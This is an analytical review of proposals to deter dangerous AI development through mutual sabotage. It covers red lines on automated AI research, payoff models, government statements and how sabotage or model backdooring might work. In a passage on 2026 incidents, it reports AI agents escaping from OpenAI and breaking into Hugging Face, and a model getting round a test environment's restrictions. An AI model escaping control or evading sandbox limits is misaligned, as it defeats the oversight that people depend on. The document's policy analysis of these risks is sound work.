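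METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping Anthropic's competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. A foreign agency whose spies obtained every document would face the same difficulty, and would have fewer chances to ask the staff what the documents meant.

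Anthropic has also set a line for itself that, unlike the proposed red line, includes a number. As Cotra describes it, the company will have reached "dramatic acceleration" when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible reason for the increase. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

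Anthropic's estimate had been close to the threshold for months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report from August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

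A government relying on published results would have been further behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that public models alone are consistent with a single jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration shows up only when unreleased models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which the company's AI leads its research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of the year. Extrapolating like this is a crude way to forecast, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

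At the start of December 2026, an outside state could fairly have said that neither company was known to have crossed the proposed red line, since people still took part in the research at both. This counts in favour of Hendrycks and Khoja, because even a loosely worded line can produce agreement when nobody is very near it. But the state could not have said how near the companies were. Suppose the share of code changes that needed a human at some laboratory fell from 80 per cent to 40, then to 20 and 10. Its rivals would have to decide which of these figures was alarming, though the research would not be "fully autonomous" at any of them. A state that preferred to act on speed would have had to rely on an estimate somewhere between 1.1 and 2.9.

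### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis would move the red line to the physical inputs. Rivals could threaten to respond when a country made advanced chips or gathered enough of them in datacentres to train the most capable models. The threat would then prevent advanced AI development from starting, whereas MAIM is meant to police development already under way.

Such a line does better on his first two conditions. No one can build frontier AI without large numbers of chips, and chip factories and big datacentres take years to build and are hard to conceal. Rivals would have far longer to notice and argue about what they had seen. Counting chips would also require less interpretation than assessing a research programme.

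Barnett and Scher go further and suggest that countries could dismantle some of the datacentres and chip factories they already have. They compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries scrapped existing warships. They also suggest a possible international ban on putting datacentres in bunkers or on submarines. Having fewer chips would lengthen breakout time, and banning hidden sites would make cheating easier to spot.

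Abecassis's approach would require large sacrifices, and he acknowledges that it would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI. Hospitals and software companies use the same kinds of chips as a recursion would. A government that accepted the line would have to give up services that threatened nobody, because a rival could not tell from the number of chips what they were being used for. The government would also have to abandon much of the competitiveness part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which advises the United States to make more chips at home.

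The line has also become harder to draw since he proposed it. According to 鲍, Google alone was spending about $200 billion on datacentres and related equipment in 2026 and planned to spend more in 2027. A threat might once have deterred companies from building, but now it would have to make them stop using what they had already built, and people usually fight harder to keep something than to get it. A limit on chips would also weaken as methods improved. If the computing power needed for the same work halved each year, a cap of 100,000 chips would allow as much work after two years as a cap of 400,000 did at the start.

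Hendrycks and Khoja do not rule out earlier red lines. If a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as one, they think the inspections that MAIM encourages could help states commit to lines with wider safety margins. Their disagreement with Abecassis is partly about order. They would start with a late line that needs little cooperation and move it earlier as states learned to check on one another, but Abecassis fears that the late line will fail before states learn to do this.

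### Enforcing a limit

Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a moratorium backed by air strikes also relied on force, but he wanted an agreement first. MAIM has no signatories, at least to begin with, and it allows frontier development until a rival finds it destabilizing. Abecassis says Yudkowsky's plan assumes that outsiders can monitor and interrupt some level of progress, and that interrupting it would hold off smarter-than-human AI. MAIM depends on the same assumption, which is easier to believe when a whole datacentre is forbidden than when only some of the research inside it is.

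Barnett and Scher describe four possible futures, including one of mutual sabotage. In "Off Switch and Halt", which they favour, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and eventually use them. In "US National Project", the American government races for control of AI worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies in the lead and little regulation. "Threat of Sabotage" is their version of MAIM, in which fear of interference keeps everybody's AI weak. They rate the dangers in each, including "lock-in", where a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent.

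| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher, who made these judgements, regard human extinction as the likely result of the current course. Even so, they think sabotage would make loss of control less likely than either a national race or light regulation would, because it would slow AI down. They still don't consider the danger low, because states might stop threatening one another and still be reckless. They imagine the United States and China finding a credible way to promise not to seek dominance, then rushing to superintelligence anyway for the money. Each country might tolerate the other's project even though either project could go wrong.

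Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that governments would recognise when to act. For MAIM to work, he writes, everyone has to take superintelligence seriously and be confident that at least one rival does too. They must also expect that rival to try to stop them, and expect the attempt either to succeed or to lead to total war. He thinks leaders might miss what was happening, fail to grasp its implications, or consider it only probable and decide that this was not enough to risk a war. He points out that the nuclear bomb has a much clearer threshold than superintelligence, yet North Korea still gambled correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it. He is also unsure what a few months of delay would achieve.

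Yet he does not reject the proposal. He thinks governments should have the ability to carry out such a plan, as far as they can, even if they never adopt it as policy. This is a more modest use for sabotage than Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. The preparations would not deter a rival that had never heard of them, but they would give a government a way to respond if it saw a recursion begin and believed the result would be uncontrollable.

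In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026), David Manheim proposes enforcement that does not require anyone to notice a violation in time. He calls for a broad public agreement that anyone who breaks a widely endorsed limit on AI should lose more than they gained by it. The superintelligence itself would enforce the agreement. If it shared human values well enough to understand treachery, it could punish the people who had cheated to build it, or refuse to reward them. If it did not, they would have been foolish to build it at all. Someone planning to cheat would have to worry about this even if no government ever found out, since the agreement would probably be in the AI's training data.

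Manheim says that the proposal would not be enough to ensure safety and that companies and countries would still have to negotiate the rules. He hopes only to shift incentives a little. The proposal would have the least effect on a government that expected its superintelligence to obey orders. Manheim replies that an AI that disregarded its makers' promises would be untrustworthy and would be a disaster for them too, but a government that believed this would already have a strong reason not to race. If the government was wrong and the AI escaped human control, the punishment would not help either, because the AI would have no particular reason to enforce a human agreement.

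## Whether the deterrent depends on fear of losing control

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government has reason to interfere with a rival's AI project if it expects the rival either to dominate or to lose control of the AI. But governments might threaten the same projects at the same moments even if they did not know that AI could escape human control.

Other writers on the subject often leave out the fear of losing control. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reduce the proposal to four steps. The first is that superintelligence brings world domination, and the last is that China and the United States settle for slower progress to avoid a war. None of the steps involves uncontrolled AI, although Wildeford and Delaney share the worry about it and warn of a catastrophe "where everyone loses". *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race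 for Advanced AI* sets out the variables that push states towards preventive military action. It examines whether two motives related to power could tempt states to fight over artificial general intelligence, namely gaining its advantages and denying them to rivals.

### When the risk of an accident makes no difference

A small model can show when the fear of an accident matters. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and none of the writers in this debate uses it. Suppose a government believes that a rival's project will produce superintelligence unless somebody stops it. The government attacks if

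s × [qL + (1 − q)D] > C

Here q is the chance that the rival loses control of its AI, and L is the harm the government would then suffer. D is the harm it would suffer if the rival kept control and used the AI to dominate others. The chance that sabotage works is s, and C is the cost of sabotage, including the risk of retaliation. Let L be 100, s be one half and C be 20.

A government might think domination would be nearly as bad as an uncontrolled AI, so that D is 90. If it puts the chance of an accident at 1 per cent, it expects a harm of 90.1. Sabotage would prevent half of that, about 45, which is more than twice the harm it expects from attacking. If it puts the chance at 50 per cent, sabotage would prevent 47.5. The government would attack in both cases, and would do so even if it were certain that its rival would keep control.

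Now suppose the government has little to fear from the rival's success, so D is only 10. Sabotage is then worth 5 + 45q, which exceeds the cost of 20 only if q is more than one third. The government's decision would then depend on whether it accepts the scientist's argument.

The dividing line is the cost of sabotage divided by its chance of success, which is 40 with these numbers. When domination would do more harm than that, the chance of an accident has no effect on the decision. Below that line, the government needs a higher chance of an accident before it attacks, and the less it fears domination, the higher that chance has to be:

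| Harm from domination (D) | The government attacks if the chance of lost control (q) is |
|---|---|
| 90 | anything at all |
| 30 | above 14% |
| 20 | above 25% |
| 10 | above 33% |
| 0 | above 40% |

This is a problem for the dilemma at the centre of the proposal. If domination and an accident were equally bad, D would equal L, and the expression in brackets would equal L whatever q is. The more firmly someone insists that both outcomes threaten a state's survival, the less it matters which is more likely. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also treats the two as equally bad for a state that cares above all about surviving.

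Fear of an accident might still matter for the severe responses on the escalation ladder. Suppose that hackers could not stop the project and a missile strike would cost 48. With D at 90, fear of domination alone would make a strike worth only 45, so the government would attack only if it put the chance of lost control above 60 per cent. Fear of uncontrolled AI could therefore lead a government to bomb a datacentre that it would otherwise only have hacked. But this holds only in the narrow range where a strike costs between 45 and 50. Below that range the government would strike anyway, and above it a strike would never be worthwhile.

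The fear of losing control also matters if the fear of domination is mistaken. A nuclear power that accepted Fearon's argument about retaliation would have a low D, so its decision would depend on q. Hendrycks and colleagues think a full-throttle recursion would probably escape control, so they could still expect such a government to attack. But some researchers and company heads put the chance of catastrophe from AI as a whole at 10 to 25 per cent. A government that relied on one of those estimates might well leave its rival alone, because with D at 10 it would attack only if the chance were above one third.

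### Racers who stay level

How much a government fears domination depends on how far ahead its rival could get. If American and Chinese laboratories reached new abilities within weeks of each other, neither government would have much reason to expect domination. A defender of the proposal concedes this in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, arguing that the gap between two states' AIs creates the danger, however powerful either AI is. If both states are confident that the gap will stay small, the commenter writes, "there is less of an incentive for either party to maim". The commenter says another incentive is a high risk that the rival will lose control of its AI.

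That other incentive looks weak for a government running a similar project of its own. The model above counts only the rival's project. Suppose instead that two states are level, that neither fears domination, and that each project has the same independent chance q of escaping control. If one state destroys the other's project, it still has to live with the risk from its own. It gains only in the case where its own project would have stayed under control and its rival's would not, which has a chance of q(1 − q). The attack is then worth

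s × L × q(1 − q)

With the same numbers, sabotage is worth 50 × q(1 − q), which is never more than 12.5. That is less than the 20 a state loses by carrying it out, so neither state attacks, however dangerous it thinks the technology is. Even when q is 30 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the two projects escapes control is 51 per cent, neither attacks. Sabotage would be worth 50q to a government that had no project or was prepared to stop its own, and that government would attack once q passed 40 per cent.

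If a quiet cyberattack cost only 5, the two racers would start attacking each other when q rose above about 11 per cent. But whatever the numbers, a state that accepts the risk of an accident in its own laboratories gets less safety from wrecking somebody else's, so it has less reason to try. If the United States were running its own recursion while telling China to stop one because it was too dangerous, Chinese officials would reasonably suspect another motive.

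The two fears can even lead to opposite actions. The commenter counts stealing a rival's model as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. A government worried about the balance of power might find theft ideal, since it costs little and hurts nobody. Someone worried mainly about accidents would prefer almost any other form of sabotage, because theft leaves two governments with the dangerous model, and the thieves may not have anyone who understands how its makers kept it under control.

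Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by asking how a state could race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not know what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The state might keep its project secret, which they consider unlikely given the size of the datacentres. Or its rivals might think they had a good enough chance of winning the race themselves. This last condition requires a very close race in which both sides put almost all their resources into speed. A laboratory that is two weeks ahead can't spend six months on tests, so the leader couldn't use its advantage to pause and make the technology safe, as advocates of racing often say it could. A race close enough to avoid war would therefore make it harder to keep control of the technology.

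Defenders of the proposal, including the commenter, can reply that rivals would not stay level for long once a recursion began. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure, because China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and they thought it could stay competitive by stealing American models. If the commenter is right, states will fear a rival's recursion enough for the deterrent to work, but they will again be afraid of domination. Two states that started recursions in the same month and kept pace with each other would have little reason to interfere with each other's projects, even though either project could still escape human control.

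### What allies could do

Allies, whose alarm Hendrycks and Khoja mention in passing, are the clearest case in which fear of losing control could be decisive. An American superintelligence would threaten Britain's independence much less than it would threaten China's, but if the United States lost control of it, the result would be just as bad for both countries.

An ally, though, would have a great deal to lose from sabotage. A British government caught spoiling an American training run might lose American intelligence, military protection and a good deal of trade. If those losses came to 60 in the model, the attack wouldn't be justified however likely an accident was, because sabotage that works half the time can't be worth more than 50. A friendly relationship makes the risk of an accident decisive, but it also makes a maiming attack a poor response.

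Allies have less drastic ways to object than an attack. American AI companies depend on chips from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from the Netherlands. A group of friendly governments could restrict these supplies or refuse to host American datacentres. They could also send experts to examine a project and report publicly what they found. An American president might take their objections more seriously than a Chinese warning, because allies have no interest in seeing the United States lose to China. These measures would also hurt the allies, who would be turning away customers and might end up with less influence over the technology.

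### A reason for the racer to hold back

Domination is bad for everyone except the state that achieves it, but losing control of an AI is bad for that state too. Fear of losing control can therefore restrain a government that nobody has threatened.

Katzke and Futerman argue that people who favour a race have more reason than others to fear losing control of AI. They argue from the advocates' own beliefs and take no position on how likely an accident is. The advocates believe superintelligence would defeat a great power's armed forces, so a government that lost control of it would face something able to defeat its own. The advocates also have to assume that AI would improve extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. But fast progress leaves little time to find ways of controlling each new system, and methods that worked on a much weaker one might fail.

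Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a state can dominate others with AI only while it controls the AI, so anything that makes an accident more likely makes victory less likely. Haste is dangerous, they argue, because if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it, and half as long to use it for safety research. Haste also makes tests for dangerous behaviour much less useful, because a bad result helps only if the developer is able to stop.

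A government could understand all this and still race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that, if it holds back, China will go ahead, which would end in either an accident or Chinese dominance. If the American government considers all these outcomes equally bad, it will race, accepting a 10 per cent risk to the whole of humanity. It would hold back only if it thought the danger from China was below 10 per cent.

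If the United States could sabotage three out of five Chinese attempts, the danger would fall from 20 per cent to 8, and holding back would become the safer choice. On this view, the ability to sabotage is useful because it reassures the government that has it, so that government can hold back for fear of an accident. China would need the same reassurance about the United States.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a series of payoff tables to show how the choice changes as governments learn more about the risks. Each row below gives the payoff to one of two states in each of the four possible outcomes:

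| What the state takes into account | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubts that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Adding the dangers of a race makes the worst likely outcome worse but does not change the choice, so two governments could both be very afraid of a race and still run one. A state still gets 4 rather than 3 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 1 rather than 0 against a rival that races.

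The choice changes only when racing alone becomes less attractive and holding back together becomes more attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone partly because the winner might lose control of the AI it had built. In the bottom row, each state does best by holding back if it expects the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back if p is more than one third.

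*The Manhattan Trap* gives a state a payoff of 10 when both states hold back, 2 when it races alone, 0 when it holds back alone and 1 when both race. With those payoffs, holding back makes sense if there is at least a one in nine chance that the other state will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying heavily on specific numbers beyond their order, so neither threshold is a forecast. But the comparison illustrates Katzke and Futerman's verbal argument that the more two states would gain by avoiding a race, the less they have to trust each other before it makes sense to stop.

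Fear of an accident is well suited to producing this kind of agreement because both states want to avoid one. The leading state may gain more from the agreement, since control is most likely to fail first in its own laboratory. A slowdown meant to preserve the balance of power, by contrast, requires the leader to give up an advantage for the benefit of the state behind.

A government that thought extinction far worse than domination would not need an agreement to hold back. It would rather hold back alone than take part in a race, so if the payoffs in the bottom row were otherwise unchanged, it would hold back whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to "run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Their argument does not require governments to think this way, and they do not expect them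 to. A defence minister who told voters that the country should accept Chinese rule to avoid a 10 per cent chance of an accident would probably lose office.

A standoff based on fear of domination could also make AI harder to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that in a standoff lasting years, each government would want AI systems that strongly favoured its own side, monitored rivals and acted against them. Training for those purposes might make the systems more inclined to seek power. They concede that governments would probably train their AI to serve national interests even without a standoff, and that deterrence could give researchers more time to work on safety. They can't tell which effect would be larger.

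### What governments have said

Official statements from 2025 and 2026 show that some governments now take loss of control seriously. The House of Lords Library quotes a warning from a British security-service speech that it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to do harm, even if it never "means" to. The Library also describes the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, commissioned by 30 countries, which covers both active loss of control and the passive kind, in which people stop exercising proper oversight.

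On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham went much further, warning that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control, which he called a dangerous tipping point. In the statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he said he wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control over AI. The government's AI Security Institute had briefed him on the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

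Burnham's "line in the sand" is close to the red line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but he attached no penalty to crossing it. He promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
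- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's prime minister also offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute, and he phoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to press them on how worried they were. He fears what may happen in laboratories that belong mostly to American companies, and he is responding as an ally might be expected to, with standards, inspections and phone calls.

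Chinese official documents have described the danger since 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the warnings to a safety framework published in September 2024 under the guidance of the national cyberspace regulator. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Beijing has since issued a framework warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, which sounds much like the early stages of a recursion.

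So far China has directed these worries mostly at its own industry. Guidelines issued in May 2026 require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and leave final decisions to users. When Chinese officials discuss American AI, they seem to worry mainly about its power. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. Either an escaped model or one under human control could do that, and he proposed strengthening China's security in response.

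Accidents in the summer of 2026 gave the United States and China concrete reasons to worry about losing control of AI. In July, AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the break-in after finding the more tightly restricted American models less useful. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Both incidents were small compared with an AI that nobody can stop.

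None of these statements threatens sabotage, and the officials who talk about losing control are mostly proposing rules. The most open calls to prepare for force have come from outside government, and the people who talk about force are mostly worried about a rival's success. The former Obama administration official who raised the possibility of strikes on Chinese datacentres wanted to keep China from reaching AGI, according to Wilkins. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from an American think tank, is about how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence through AGI. These sources are all public, and governments may have plans that they keep secret.

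The two countries are also far from agreeing to slow down together. The Straits Times notes that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic, and that President Trump dismissed warnings of doom to protect the American lead over China. The *Global Times* had some grounds for suspicion, since Anthropic's chief executive has also written about turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage. Thorbecke wants the two countries to slow the race and set up direct channels for their companies and researchers to share safety information. Such channels would give each side some evidence that the other's fear was real. For example, an engineer in Beijing who had seen the records of an American accident would find it harder to dismiss the warnings as a trick.

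## Whether states would carry out sabotage threats and yield to them

Governments have begun to talk publicly about uncontrolled AI, but none has openly threatened to sabotage a rival's datacentre over it. For the deterrent to work, a government would have to be willing to attack, the attack would have to do enough damage to matter, and the other government would have to prefer stopping its AI project to fighting back. Leaders have believed threats of nuclear retaliation for decades, so Wildeford and Delaney ask what makes those threats believable and whether threats to sabotage AI projects share those features.

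### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features of nuclear deterrence, building partly on the work of Rehman and colleagues. They find that four are missing for AI and three are doubtful. But their list describes retaliation, and Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM as preemption, which does not need all of the features. The last column of the table covers what a preemptive scheme would still need.

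| Nuclear deterrence has | Wildeford and Delaney's verdict on AI | Needed for preemption? |
|---|---|---|
| An unmistakable act to respond to | Missing, because AI advances in small steps | Yes |
| Warning in time to react | Missing, because projects may be hidden or hard to assess | Yes |
| Certainty about who attacked | Missing, because AI could imitate another country's hackers | Mostly not |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Doubtful | No |
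| A response that almost certainly works | Doubtful, because owners can rebuild sites or move the work | Yes |
| Weapons that stay under control | Doubtful, because AI might escape | No, but its absence adds a motive |
| An understanding of all this on both sides | Missing | Yes |

A state retaliating for a nuclear attack must know who attacked it, whereas a saboteur only needs to know whose AI project it is targeting, which is usually obvious. The saboteur may benefit from being hard to identify, since the victim cannot easily threaten reprisals against an unknown attacker. But it can't bargain while it stays anonymous, because demanding inspections in return for leaving a datacentre alone means admitting that it is responsible for the sabotage.

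A government can leave an enemy's missiles alone for fifty years because missiles in a silo do not become more dangerous by themselves. It may feel unable to leave alone an AI project that could escape its owners' control. This difference makes MAIM tenser than nuclear deterrence, but also makes an attack more plausible.

A preemptive scheme faces problems with both the red line and the warning time. It also depends heavily on how likely an attack is to work. A nuclear power can threaten terrible harm even if it expects some of its missiles to fail, but a state whose sabotage fails has revealed its hostility and gained nothing. Deterrence also requires mutual understanding, because a government cannot be deterred by an attack it doesn't expect, even if a surprise attack would succeed.

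Wildeford and Delaney's main objection is that a rival could deter the sabotage. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, under which the US might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same policy to argue that a vague threat can work. If such a threat protects the power grid, it might also protect American datacentres from China, particularly if an attack on a datacentre cut off the power to a city.

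The United States could try to strengthen this effect. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI, hardens its projects and keeps rivals guessing about how advanced those projects are. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation. The promise would have its own credibility problem, because Chinese officials would know that an American president might not start a war over a spoiled training run.

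### Delaney's three steps

Delaney returned to the subject alone in December 2025. He broke the forecast behind MAIM into three claims and estimated how likely each one was, given the ones before it:

1. China expects to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. China then attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
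3. The United States backs down rather than risk a third world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. Delaney defines disempowerment as the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power. He treats China as the attacker for simplicity, but notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it has no other way to compete in AI.

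China's fear depends partly on how fast AI improves. If AI improved extremely fast, the Chinese government might not notice in time, and if it improved slowly, the United States might never get far enough ahead to frighten it. Delaney thinks a recursion lasting months to years falls between these extremes. He expects Chinese spies to follow American work closely, but a spy can report what a laboratory has built without knowing what it will lead to. He also says that influential people in China are more inclined than Americans to doubt that today's language models can develop into superintelligence, so they might focus on other methods and be unprepared if language models succeed.

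Like Fearon, Delaney thinks even superintelligence would struggle to defeat a nuclear arsenal. A country can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attempt to disable every missile would probably miss dozens of warheads. He still settles on an estimate of 70 per cent, because he expects Chinese officials to take AI much more seriously as they see what it can do.

The main reason for China to attack is that it could not trust American promises. Delaney suggests a promise that might be a little harder to break. American developers could write into the rules for their models that the AI must never help to overthrow a foreign government, and must block attempts to build a replacement without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept this limit. He also distinguishes a country that can defeat anyone from one that can do so with negligible losses. The United States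 might become the first kind of country and still leave China alone, because it would lose trade and perhaps a few cities in a confrontation.

Fear of escalation is the main reason for China to hold back. Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity, from hacking to the use of nuclear weapons, and thinks each is much less likely than the one before. China apparently has no long-range missile that the United States could recognise as non-nuclear in flight, so a conventional strike on a datacentre might look like the start of a nuclear war. China might also prefer to steal American models and stay close behind. But an attack on American datacentres would seem much more plausible if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

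Delaney thinks the United States might back down because its voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. Both countries could survive a settlement as great powers, and China would probably agree to limit its own AI too, since sabotaging American projects while racing ahead with its own would make American escalation more likely. A president could also avoid appearing to surrender by saying that the slowdown was for safety. Fear of losing control of AI could therefore help the deterrent in another way, by giving a threatened government a respectable reason to meet its rival's demands.

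The United States might not yield. Hawks might prevail in Washington, or officials might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that it didn't act on. American developers might also find that they could continue despite the attacks by working in protected buildings or spreading the work over many sites.

### What the 25 per cent measures

Delaney's 25 per cent is better understood as the chance that China sabotages American AI successfully and the United States then yields. He presents it as the chance that these events will slow AI development by at least six months, but his definitions imply a higher figure for that. The second claim already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of that much delay is at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, whatever the United States does afterwards.

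The calculation also leaves out the best outcome under MAIM. If American leaders are so sure China would attack that they never begin to race, China has nothing to sabotage. The second claim is then false, and the calculation counts a complete success for deterrence as a failure. Delaney notes that a government that expects to be attacked and to back down may do best not to race, at least visibly, but he does not assign this possibility a probability.

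He describes the three claims as "largely independent", which is harder to defend. He doesn't strictly need this assumption, because each of his figures is supposed to be conditional on the earlier claims, and conditional probabilities can be multiplied even when events affect one another. The assumption matters only if he estimated each claim's probability more or less by itself, which is an easy mistake to make.

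If he did, 25 per cent is probably too low, because the same facts would make both an attack and an American retreat more likely. Suppose there is an even chance that AI projects are fragile. If they are, China attacks successfully 90 per cent of the time and the United States then backs down 80 per cent of the time. If they are sturdy, the figures are 30 and 40 per cent. Each claim still has a 60 per cent chance overall, but the chance of both is 42 per cent instead of 36, and the final estimate rises from 25 per cent to 29.

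American resolve has a similar effect. Delaney points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. So the attacks that do happen will tend to be ones where China expected the United States to give in, and sometimes that expectation will be correct.

These corrections are small compared with the disagreement over the inputs. One reader commenting on Delaney's essay puts the chance of Chinese alarm at 90 per cent, of low-level sabotage at about 95 per cent and of the United States backing down at 70 per cent, which together give about 60 per cent. Another reader doubts that China's leaders would ever be confident that superintelligence threatened their rule, since Chinese technology companies could always claim to be only slightly behind. If such doubts lowered the chance of Chinese alarm to 30 per cent, Delaney's other estimates would give an overall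 chance of 11 per cent.

The first reader's figure is higher largely because that reader defines sabotage more broadly, counting persistent hacking even if it delayed American laboratories by only a few weeks. The same reader gives only a 20 per cent chance that China would go as far as direct strikes. Governments already hack each other, so it is easy to believe that they would do so over AI, but much less clear that they would do anything drastic enough to make a rival stop.

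### Stopping a project or delaying it

Hendrycks and colleagues base their proposal partly on the "relative ease" of sabotaging an AI project. MIRI's David Abecassis thinks the damage would be easy to repair. During training, developers regularly save copies of a model (checkpoints) and measure its performance closely. If someone interfered with the training, the developers could resume from the last good copy. They would lose the work done since then, which might be a day's or a month's, depending on how soon they noticed.

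Destroying hardware does more lasting harm, but the attacker has to destroy a lot of it. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much. If a project has T months of work left and permanently loses a fraction f of its chips, and the work slows in proportion, the delay is

T × f / (1 − f)

A project with a year to go that loses 11 per cent of its chips finishes about six weeks late. An attacker would have to destroy a third of the chips to delay it by Delaney's six months, and half to delay it by a year. These figures overstate the delay, because the owner could buy new chips or take them from other work. If a company used half of its chips for research and half for customers, it could lose a third of the total and still continue the research at full speed by cutting back its service to customers.

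Abecassis doubts that attacks could reach enough of the hardware, because different organisations operate it and it comes in different makes. Operators who saw equipment failing could also switch off the rest to protect it. Wildeford and Delaney add that companies can rebuild destroyed datacentres or move the work to others, and that developers are learning to train models across several sites.

But Delaney's own essay also notes that computing power for advanced AI is now very concentrated, so a few sites may hold most of what a project needs. Protecting those sites would take money and time, and a rival could catch up in the meantime. A project can restore a model from a saved copy in hours, but replacing 100,000 destroyed chips might take years if the same conflict disrupted the factories in Taiwan. A defender of the proposal, replying under Wildeford and Delaney's article, argues that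 states can already cripple any project that depends on a vast concentration of computing power.

An attacker could also leave the hardware intact and destroy the owner's trust in its models. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so. Saved copies would then be less useful, because nobody would know which were clean. The American armed forces might refuse to rely on the models. If the government used them anyway, it would be giving important work to an AI that might not do what its makers intended, so this sabotage could make a loss of control more likely.

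Whatever leverage sabotage provides will shrink as AI gets cheaper to train. One of Delaney's readers estimates that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, and a government could hide the necessary computers much more easily. The reader expects several years of low-level sabotage, then a fast, secret race once sabotage stops working.

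A saboteur might still need only a delay. When Wildeford and Delaney wrote, China was about six months behind the United States, so a six-month delay to American work would have closed the gap if China kept going. If the two countries sabotaged each other equally, the gap would stay the same. That would not help the trailing country catch up, but the extra time might help everyone if researchers used it to learn how to control more advanced AI.

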